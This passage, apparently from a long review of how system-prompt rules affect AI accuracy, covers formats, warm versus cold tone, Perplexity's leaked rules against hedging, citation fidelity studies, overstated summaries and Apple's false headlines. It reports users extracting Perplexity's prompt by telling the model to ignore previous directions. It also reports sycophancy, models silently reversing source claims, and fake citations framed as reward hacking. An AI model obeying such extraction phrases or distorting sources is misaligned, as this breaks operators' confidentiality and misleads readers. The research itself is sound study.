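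Even accuracy holds up less well when the format demands more. *The Format Tax* required little more than one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's format also required the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step. The table shows accuracy on hard maths problems with ordinary step-by-step working, with Fan's requirements in prose, and with the same requirements in JSON.

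| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku, which had performed well with the simpler formats, lost 36 points, largely because the token limit cut off its answers. GPT-4o mini's loss remained when Fan raised the limit. Letting the models reason freely before filling in the fields recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

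Fan argues that the best models would also lose accuracy on problems hard enough to challenge them, and reports that JSON lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition maths from 96.2% to 91.0%. The difference is only seven answers out of 133, so it's weak evidence for a general rule.

### Warm and cold tone

Some operators want a model to sound impersonal, while others want it to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested both styles, mainly through training, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten answers.

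The warm models made more mistakes on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm answers were shorter, but this explained little of the increase. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from one small model on one test, so an operator relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

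To check whether the training process itself caused the warm models' errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style ("direct, concise and emotionally neutral"). The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B, which training made less human-like without lowering its score on RewardBench, a test of judging which of two answers is better.

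This is the closest to a direct test of impersonality, and it suggests that a model can sound impersonal without becoming less accurate. The cold style was also concise, whereas in the Phare results, instructions to be brief led many models to accept false stories. A model trained on short, neutral answers may handle false claims better than one only instructed to be brief. But the two studies used different questions and models, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their warm and cold examples may differ in more than warmth. They also measured errors, but not whether the cold answers left more out.

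The researchers also tried system prompts that made models warmer, but none that asked for a cold tone. The warm prompts had smaller and less consistent effects than training, although accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. The closest evidence on a cold-tone prompt comes from the professional-tone rule, which made the answers of two small models 13% and 20% less comprehensive.

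## Perplexity's rules to cite and not to hedge

Operators can forbid hedging as well as require it. Perplexity seems to have forbidden it since 2024, in system prompts that also tell the model to cite its sources. The company's "answer engine" searches the web and has a language model write an answer from the results. According to Common Sense Media, it reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users in 2026. The two rules are worth studying together because hedges help readers decide which claims to check using the citations.

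### What the leaked prompts contain

Perplexity doesn't seem to publish its system prompts. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from users who got the model to repeat its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore its previous directions and give the first 100 words of its prompt. Willison (2023) posted one of these extracted prompts in January 2023, and the website elifuzz has collected several later ones. PromptHub's *Perplexity.ai* contains a version from Perplexity's Mac app.

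| Date of text | Length | Citations | If the search results don't help | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | At most 80 words | By number, only the most relevant results | Use only the search results | No rule |
| March 2024 | More than 100 words, but concise | At the end of sentences, when needed | No rule | No rule |
| May 2024 | Concise | At the end of the sentence; never say "based on the search results" | Use existing knowledge | Banned |
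| June 2024 | Detailed | At the end of the sentence | Use existing knowledge | Banned |
| October 2024 (Mac app) | Concise but comprehensive | After the sentence; never mention search results or citing | Use existing knowledge | No rule |
| February and May 2025 | Detailed | After each sentence that uses a result; never say "based on search results" | Use existing knowledge | Banned |
| April 2025 (Deep Research) | At least 10,000 words | After each sentence that uses a result | Use existing knowledge | No rule |

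The ban on hedging appears in the texts from May and June 2024, is missing from the October text, and appears again in early 2025. This may reflect differences between products more than changes of policy, since the October text comes from the Mac app and the April 2025 text comes from a tool that writes long reports.

It's also unclear what the ban covers. The prompt forbids "moralization or hedging language" and gives three phrases to avoid: "It is important to", "It is inappropriate" and "It is subjective". The first two are typical of lecturing, and none of the three expresses doubt about a fact the way "may" or "probably" does. Perplexity may only have wanted to stop the model from preaching. But a model that takes "hedging" literally would also remove "may" and "probably", even where a source used them.

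Other lines in the same prompts work against that. If the model doesn't know the answer or the question has a false premise, it should explain why. The 2025 versions also tell it to weigh all the evidence in the sources, but add that "a partial answer is better than no answer".

These texts may be incomplete or partly wrong, because a model can misquote its instructions. The same phrases recur in captures made months apart, so outright invention is unlikely. Mintlify's *Perplexity*, a summary of a later prompt, lists the same rules, but it may be based on one of the same leaks. In a Hacker News discussion of the 2023 leak, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out that this method exposes only the final stage, in which the model writes for the user. Earlier stages may have their own prompts. The 2025 texts support this, because they describe another system that has already planned the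 work and run the searches.

### What the company has confirmed

The closest thing to confirmation of the leaks is a June 2024 interview with Perplexity's chief executive, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*. Srinivas says the company instructs its model to write a concise answer from the retrieved paragraphs and footnote every sentence. He compares this to academic writing, where a sentence without a citation or an experimental result behind it is more like an opinion. The transcript supports the leaks on citation and brevity but doesn't show whether the ban on hedging is real.

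Srinivas contradicts some of the leaked prompts on another point. He says the model isn't supposed to say anything it didn't retrieve and should admit when the sources are too thin for a good answer. The December 2022 prompt fits this description, but the May and June 2024 prompts tell the model to fall back on existing knowledge. Srinivas may have been describing a principle rather than the current wording. He also says the method isn't foolproof.

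A rule requiring a footnote for every sentence would put a lot of pressure on the model to attach ill-fitting sources. The leaked wording requires a citation only where the model uses a search result, so a sentence from memory can go without one. Readers could treat a missing citation as a warning, though most people would understand that only if the product explained it.

A prompt of this kind can probably change how the model uses its sources but not which sources it gets. The forum post *The Reason Perplexity Doesn't Work on Pickaxe* reports that a developer's system prompt reaches Perplexity's model only after the search. According to the post, Perplexity's documentation says that an instruction such as "search only on Wikipedia" has no effect in the system prompt.

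### One question under the rules

Suppose someone asks whether walnut-leaf tea relieves hay fever, and the search returns three pages. (The question, the pages and the answers are all invented.)

- Page 1 reports a trial of 24 people in which tea drinkers sneezed less. Its authors call the result preliminary.
- Page 2 reports a trial of 310 people that found no benefit.
- Page 3 belongs to a company that sells the tea and says that it relieves hay fever.

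| Instructions | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| No rules on hedging or mentioning the search | Probably not. A trial of 310 people found no benefit (2). Another found less sneezing, but it had only 24 people and its authors called the result preliminary (1). The only other page I found is from a company that sells the tea (3). |
| Perplexity's rules, with the doubt kept | Walnut-leaf tea did not relieve hay fever in a trial of 310 people (2). A trial of 24 people found less sneezing, which its authors called a preliminary result (1). |
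| Perplexity's rules, with the doubt lost | Walnut-leaf tea relieves hay fever (3). People who drank it in a clinical trial sneezed less (1). |

The second answer shows that the rules don't force the model to mislead anyone. It contains no hedge, but it reports both results and the size of each trial, so readers can work out that the tea probably doesn't help. The ban removes only the quickest way to express doubt, a word like "probably".

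The third answer follows the same rules but is badly misleading. Several instructions make it more likely. Under the May 2024 prompt, it is "EXTREMELY IMPORTANT to directly answer the query", and the model must cite only the most relevant results. The seller's page has the most direct answer of the three. The misleading answer would still score 100% for both citation recall and citation precision.

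Weak evidence is harder to handle under these rules than conflicting evidence. If the search had returned only the seller's page, an honest answer would say that no independent study turned up. The model would have no page to cite for that, and the October 2024 rule against mentioning search results prohibits the most natural way to say it. The model could still follow the instruction to explain why it doesn't know, but only without referring to the search.

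An operator could easily test this by running the prompt with and without the line on hedging, on questions whose sources are known to conflict, and counting how many qualifiers remain in the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### What hedges do for readers

A ban on hedging matters only if readers pay attention to hedges. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Copilot ones, and half were correct.

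One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
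|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

(The "No AI" figure for agreement is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.) Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly on all four measures, and the group that saw impersonal hedges on none. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording of a hedge matters. An exploratory analysis suggests that first-person hedges raised accuracy because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

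Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" also make people more cautious, though. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. The drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was smaller and not significant. When the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. An operator who wants an impersonal tone can therefore still use hedges.

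The gain in accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to a good search engine. The AI tested was wrong half the time, so doubting it was unusually helpful, and the people who had no AI did best. If the system were right 95% of the time, hedges placed at random would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

Hedges also affected whether people checked the answers. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Across the three groups with an AI, people opened at least one linked source for only about a third of the answers. Some apparently judged by the list of links alone, including one participant who assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. If a product bans hedges and relies on citations to keep readers careful, its readers may not open most of those citations.

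People also distinguish between degrees of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people were willing to rely on answers phrased in different ways.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

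The second phrase, which is impersonal, discouraged people as much as the first. A ban on hedging would remove all these distinctions, including the one between a likely answer and something close to a guess.

No published study seems to have replicated Kim and colleagues' comparison. A related experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), varied the level of detail at which an interface displayed uncertainty, not the grammar of a hedge. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often. Displaying uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking. Based on Kim and colleagues' study, Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges, but it warns designers to test them with users because such measures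 can backfire.

The best argument for a ban on hedging is that models' hedges carry little information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models already hedge little because they favour helpfulness and decisiveness. In one of those studies, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. If a model's hedges don't depend on how likely it is to be wrong, readers lose little when the hedges are removed. But this argument applies only to doubts that the model adds itself. When a source calls its own result preliminary, leaving out that qualifier distorts what the source says.

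### How well citations held up in 2026

Two large studies from 2026 checked the answers of commercial search chatbots. They give an idea of how far a reader can trust a citation without opening it. Neither isolates the effect of a prompt rule, because each gave all its models the same instructions on citing.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. A neutral system prompt left the citation style to each model, so Perplexity's product rules played no part. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 citations with those pages. On a sample, GPT-4o mini's judgments agreed well with those of human graders.

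The judge scored the fidelity of each citation from 1 to 5. A score of 1, "Fabricated", means the page doesn't contain the claim. The middle scores are for partial distortions, such as dropping an important qualifier, reversing the direction of a finding, or attaching a claim to loosely related material. A citation failed if it scored 1 or 2.

In total, 30.6% of the citations failed, with 24.5% scoring 1 and about 6% scoring 2. Most citations got either full support or none. The failure rate doesn't separate dropped qualifiers from other distortions, and a distortion that scores 3 counts as a pass. Still, the distribution suggests that lost qualifiers are a much smaller problem in these products than claims missing from the cited page. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of those claims, since a model may have learned a true fact in training and cited the wrong page for it.

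Perplexity's standard model had a failure rate of 34.1%, compared with 18.0% for its reasoning model, which gave half as many citations. Neither the reasoning nor the smaller number of citations clearly explains the difference. xAI's reasoning and standard models differed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and across the whole dataset, responses with more citations had a slightly lower failure rate per citation.

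More citations give a response more chances to contain a bad one. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed, but it averaged 12.7 per response, and 62.9% of its responses had at least one that failed. A rule to cite after every sentence would similarly increase the share of responses with a bad citation, unless it also made the model more careful.

A citation can also be faithful to a poor source, as with the tea seller's page. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The models that were most faithful to their sources often chose worse sources. Claude Haiku was unfaithful to the source in 12.3% of its citations and chose an unsuitable type of source in 30.1%. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion.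 Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those blog citations were unfaithful to the source.

The other study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories published the same day, in six languages. Every model was prompted to cite the sources it consulted.

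| Model | Responses with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that how often a model cites doesn't predict its accuracy. But the study tested only six models, and Perplexity wasn't among them. With so few models, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real link. A correlation across models also wouldn't show what happens when an operator tells one model to cite more.

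Dropped or misapplied qualifiers, such as treating a "proposed" measure as "enacted", caused only 23 of the 1,497 errors, or 1.5%. This probably understates how often models drop qualifiers, because the study counted an error only when a model chose the wrong option. The figure excludes any qualifier a model left out while explaining a correct choice.

Over 70% of the errors arose because the model found nothing useful or found a different source from the one the question was based on. One question was about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers. The BBC's Hindi service gave 7%, while English-language shipping reports gave 10% to 12%, and models that relied on the English reports were faithful to their source but marked wrong. Srinivas likewise lists conflicting sources among the causes of hallucination at Perplexity. A written answer to the seafarer question could have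 given both figures and their sources, even under a ban on hedging, but the multiple-choice format allowed only one.

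## Short summaries that change what the source said

When a model summarizes a single document, any change in meaning comes from the model, whereas an answer based on a web search can also mislead because the model chose a bad page and reported it faithfully. Scientific papers are useful for testing whether summaries preserve meaning because their authors usually word their conclusions carefully.

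### Broader claims than the paper made

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The originals were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts. Half the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

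Two coders looked in every text for three kinds of broad claim. The table applies each kind to an invented finding.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source | In the trial, 61 of 90 nurses slept better after an evening walk. |
| Present tense | About two-thirds of nurses sleep better after an evening walk. |
| Generic (no quantity) | Nurses sleep better after an evening walk. |
| Recommendation | Nurses should take an evening walk. |

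All three rewritten sentences could be false even if the trial's result is true, so they distort the source in the same way as the coffee sentence that lost its "only". Peters and Chin-Yee used the original as the standard, without asking whether the evidence justified a broader claim. They counted a text if it contained at least one broad claim, even a hedged one.

A paper concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it mentions safety, which the paper's conclusion, as quoted, does not.

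Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
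| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The instruction to be accurate made five of these six models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they offer that explanation only as a guess. Another possible explanation is that the instruction led models to write longer summaries. One broad claim is enough to count against a summary, so writing more may have given them more chances to fail. The study didn't test the effect of length.

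Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because summaries from its three versions did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. This is a weak reason to recommend Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the simple request, 40% of its summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad claim, compared with 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that did differ. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, both above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025.

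The researchers compared the models with people by using *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize medical research for other experts. These summaries of the 100 full articles contained broad claims about as often as the articles did. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times those for the experts. Odds are the number of summaries with such a claim divided by the number without, so when the claims are common, comparing odds exaggerates how much more often one group makes them. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad claim. That is an odds ratio too, and in the table 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts contained one. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might also have done worse than the *Journal Watch* experts.

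### Certainty in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this study on 2026 models. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the nearest thing to a replication, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how certain a text sounds, not how broad its claims are. They gave models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers, with a system prompt that asked for either a paraphrase or a sentence that a New York Times journalist might publish. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more confident, without being told which was the original. Its judgments matched the human annotators' average better than a typical annotator's did.

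The table shows how often the newspaper version changed the certainty of the finding.

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 was the exception and more often made findings sound less certain. Many of the changes were small, and when Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the rates for the five models in their main test fell to between 4% and 16%.

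The newspaper prompt is in effect a style rule, and it distorted more findings than the request for a paraphrase did. Claude Haiku changed the certainty of 48.1% of findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8% when it wrote as a journalist. Journalists also strengthen findings, but the human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty only 23.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the humans had other instructions and more context, but it suggests that the models overdid the style they were imitating.

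The result was more lopsided for whole abstracts. In paraphrases and one-sentence summaries of 500 abstracts, Claude Haiku made 21% of the claims more certain, about 11 times as many as it made less certain. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked this version of their measure against human judgements.

Their instruction helped, unlike the one in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. They told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The share of newspaper versions with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. The studies used different models and measures, but the wording of the instructions may also matter. This one specifically mentions certainty, whereas "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy.

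The studies' findings also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at temperature zero and recommend it for important work. In Belem and colleagues' tests, temperature zero increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. An operator therefore can't rely on it to reduce both broad claims and changes in certainty.

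*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. Asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it stated that no randomized trials existed, but answered "yes" when the correct choice was "no evidence". By contrast, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarized a statement on knee rehabilitation in at most 300 words about as well as specialists did, though a good overall rating doesn't rule out a few overstated claims.

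### Apple's false headlines

Unlike most scientific summaries, the notification summaries on Apple's phones had hardly any room for a qualifier. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, condensed a stack of notifications from one app into a single line, which the user could tap to see the originals.

On 13 December 2024, two days after its UK launch according to TechSpot, Apple Intelligence combined three BBC headlines into one notification summary. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reports that the summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", then mentioned a Syrian mother's hope that the deposed ruler Bashar al-Assad would be punished, and a police raid on the office of South Korea's president. Mangione, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, was in a Pennsylvania prison and had not shot himself.

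Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reports that the BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem" and that, according to the BBC, Apple declined to comment. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to switch the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Willison (2024) describes another error, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested".

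In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and promised an improved version. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists two more false alerts from before the suspension. One said Luke Littler had won a darts final he hadn't yet played, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The alerts carried the BBC's logo, so readers had good reason to believe the BBC had reported both claims.

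AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports that some of Apple's prompts limited summaries to 10 words, 20 words or three sentences, depending on the level of detail. The prompt for messages set the 10-word limit and told the model that it preferred "to use clauses instead of complete sentences". These prompts were in a July 2024 test version of Apple's Mac software and may not be the ones that produced the December alerts, although the Mangione summary, at 19 words, would fit the 20-word limit.

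The length limit alone doesn't explain the errors, because accurate summaries would also have fit. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is only one word longer than "Netanyahu arrested", and "Mangione charged with murder" is as short as the false version. Similarly, the seven-word correction would have passed the Phare test.

Several other features of the product could have contributed. The model had to shorten headlines that were already compressed, without access to the article, and a preference for clauses favours a bare subject and verb. The model was also small. Willison understood that it had about three billion parameters and ran on the phone. Apple doesn't seem to have published an explanation. Testing the same headlines with a larger model or a looser limit would have separated some of these causes.

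Apple had evidently expected the model to make things up. In August 2024, Willison (2024) published another prompt from the same test software. It limited email replies to 50 words and ended with instructions not to hallucinate or make up factual information. It isn't known whether the prompt for news summaries had a similar line.

### What happens when only the length changes

Some experiments vary the length of a summary while keeping the source and the model the same, but none seems to have counted broad claims as Peters and Chin-Yee did. The most useful one, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is about investment decisions. GPT-5.4 mini summarized 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls from large American companies. Two other models read either the original or the summary and judged the company's prospects as good, neutral or bad.

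The summaries of the reports were about 4% of the original length, and they changed the judgement in 31.5% of cases. Some of those changes are noise, because the judging models gave a different judgement 7.0% of the time when they read the original again. Brevity causes some of the changes too, since longer summaries shifted the judgement less across lengths from 5 to 40 bullet points, though some decisions still changed.

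At a fixed length, though, what the summaries kept also made a large difference. Lee and colleagues divided the reports into individual facts and found that caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the ordinary summaries. When the prompt asked the model to keep the context needed to interpret each point, the summaries were about as long as before but changed 21.2% of decisions instead of 31.5%, a reduction of roughly two-fifths in the changes beyond the noise.

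The researchers then added facts back to the summaries that had changed a decision. Restoring lost context reversed the change in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts reversed it in 16% to 19%. This is good evidence that the missing caveats mattered, and not just the amount of text lost. The readers were models, however, and human investors might react differently. On the earnings calls, where the ordinary summaries had kept more of the context, the new prompt helped much less (22.1% instead of 24.9%).

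Belem and colleagues also found that shorter rewrites were more likely to make a finding sound certain, as one would expect if models save words by dropping "may" and "possibly". But even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made 45% to 55% of findings more certain in the newspaper task. Models can strengthen a claim without shortening it, as in one chain of repeated paraphrases of an X-ray report, where "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

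A summary that drops hedges may drop some kinds more often than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while more formal ones were kept more often.

Long summaries can become less faithful to the source towards the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) saw this when they had GPT-4o mini summarize the same Wikipedia material in about 50, 200 and 800 words. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of the longest articles, the average support for its claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no such decline. They found that Llama, unlike Mistral, paid much more attention to its own earlier text by the final sentence, which may explain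 the decline. These are small, older models, and newer ones may stay more faithful.

Short texts also have an advantage on most faithfulness measures because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that concise answers based on retrieved documents scored higher for faithfulness than wordy ones, but that the ranking reversed once the researchers adjusted for length. An operator who uses such a score to compare a "be brief" prompt with one that allows longer answers could credit the first with making the model more careful, even if the score rose only because the model made fewer claims.

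Together, these experiments indicate that shortness contributes to distortion but isn't enough to cause it alone. A tight limit forces the model to leave things out, and without other guidance it tends to keep the main result and drop the context. A looser limit allows other errors. For an operator who needs short summaries, the easiest improvement is probably to specify what the summary must keep.

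### When the model disagrees with the source

A summary can also distort a source by correcting its conclusion, a problem that has little to do with length or style. Suppose a document reports a large study that found that seat belts cause more deaths than they prevent. A model asked to summarize the document should report that conclusion and may add that it is wrong, but it shouldn't write that the study found that seat belts save lives.

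*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of made-up documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models normally believe in one and contradicted it in the other. Another model judged the summaries. A summary passed if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. It failed if it softened or reversed the claim, inserted a word such as "falsely", or called the document fiction. Refusing to write the summary also counted as a failure.

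All 22 models and model versions reported documents they agreed with more faithfully than those they disagreed with, and in most families the gap was wider for larger models. There was almost no gap on topics where models have no firm belief. The models were also asked to reason step by step before writing the summary. The table shows the share of summaries from two of the models that passed.

| Model | Document | Summary only | Reasoning first |
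|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | agrees with the model | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | contradicts it | 66.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | agrees with the model | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | contradicts it | 69.6% | 54.3% |

Reasoning made both models less faithful, but in different ways. Llama reported claims it agreed with about as faithfully as before, but its reports of claims it disagreed with got worse, so reasoning seems to have given it more opportunity to act on its disagreement. Claude's scores fell by about 56 points on both kinds of document, so the effect of disagreement stayed the same. Claude tended to assess a document's credibility in its written reasoning, and then often presented the document as satire or a thought experiment in its summary. Zahraei and colleagues count this as a failure, and such summaries didn't help readers who wanted to know what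 the document said, although Claude was right to be suspicious because the documents were made up.

The paper describes the problem as models "silently" overriding a source, but many of Claude's failures were open refusals. When it wrote the summary directly, it refused to summarize 46.6% of the contradicting documents on safety-related topics, such as false health claims, and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. On the same topics, a version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed 46.9% of claims without comment. That figure was 6.2% before a stage of post-training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers repeated that stage on a smaller model, with faithful summaries of disagreeable documents marked as the better answers, the gap between the two kinds of document halved.

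Reasoning did not always make summaries less faithful. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of the summaries they wrote directly and 17% to 42% of those they wrote after reasoning. Reversals almost disappeared, and most failures softened the claim. Softening includes replacing "confirmed" with "claims", which many editors would consider good practice for a dubious post. The safest reading is that extra reasoning can make a summary more or less faithful, depending on whether the model uses it to work out what the source says or to judge whether the source is credible.

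Compression doesn't explain these failures either. The researchers repeated the test but asked the models to copy the document's conclusion almost word for word, which required no shortening. Most of the open models did better at this than at summarizing, but Claude's gap widened to 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

Instructing models to be faithful had mixed results here too. It raised the overall scores of most of the 15 models tested but lowered those of five. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points overall, while Gemma 3 12B lost 26.3 points on one group of socially sensitive topics. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported the claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement, which counts as faithful. The instruction was meant to stop silent corrections, but it prohibited adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out these notes as well.

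## Asking for references from memory

If an operator supplies neither documents nor a search tool, the model has to answer closed-book, from what it learned in training, and a rule to cite sources may require information it doesn't have. Models easily learn the format of references because their training data contains so many. Remembering whether two particular researchers published a particular paper in 2019 is much harder, especially if few other texts mention it. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

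The most direct test of whether asking for references makes this more common comes from Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

### 900 questions and four prompts

Naboulsi assembled 900 questions about US federal court cases, medical research and other academic work. A third have a well-known source, such as a Supreme Court decision. Another third have an obscure source, cited by 2 to 49 other works. The rest are about made-up works, so they have no correct source. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure nothing close to these works existed.

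Twelve open models answered every question. They were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, each as a base model and after each of three successive stages of post-training. Every model received each question in four versions, each with a different ending to the user's message and no system prompt.

| Prompt | What it added to the question |
|---|---|
| Question alone | Nothing |
| Citation request | Give at least two academic citations in a standard format |
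| Length request | Write at least three substantial paragraphs (no mention of sources) |
| Permission to be unsure | Say so if you aren't certain that a source exists |

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Software looked these up in scholarly and legal databases, and a model with web search judged the ones the databases hadn't confirmed. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, so an answer with no citations counted as free of fabrication.

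### A difference between two differences

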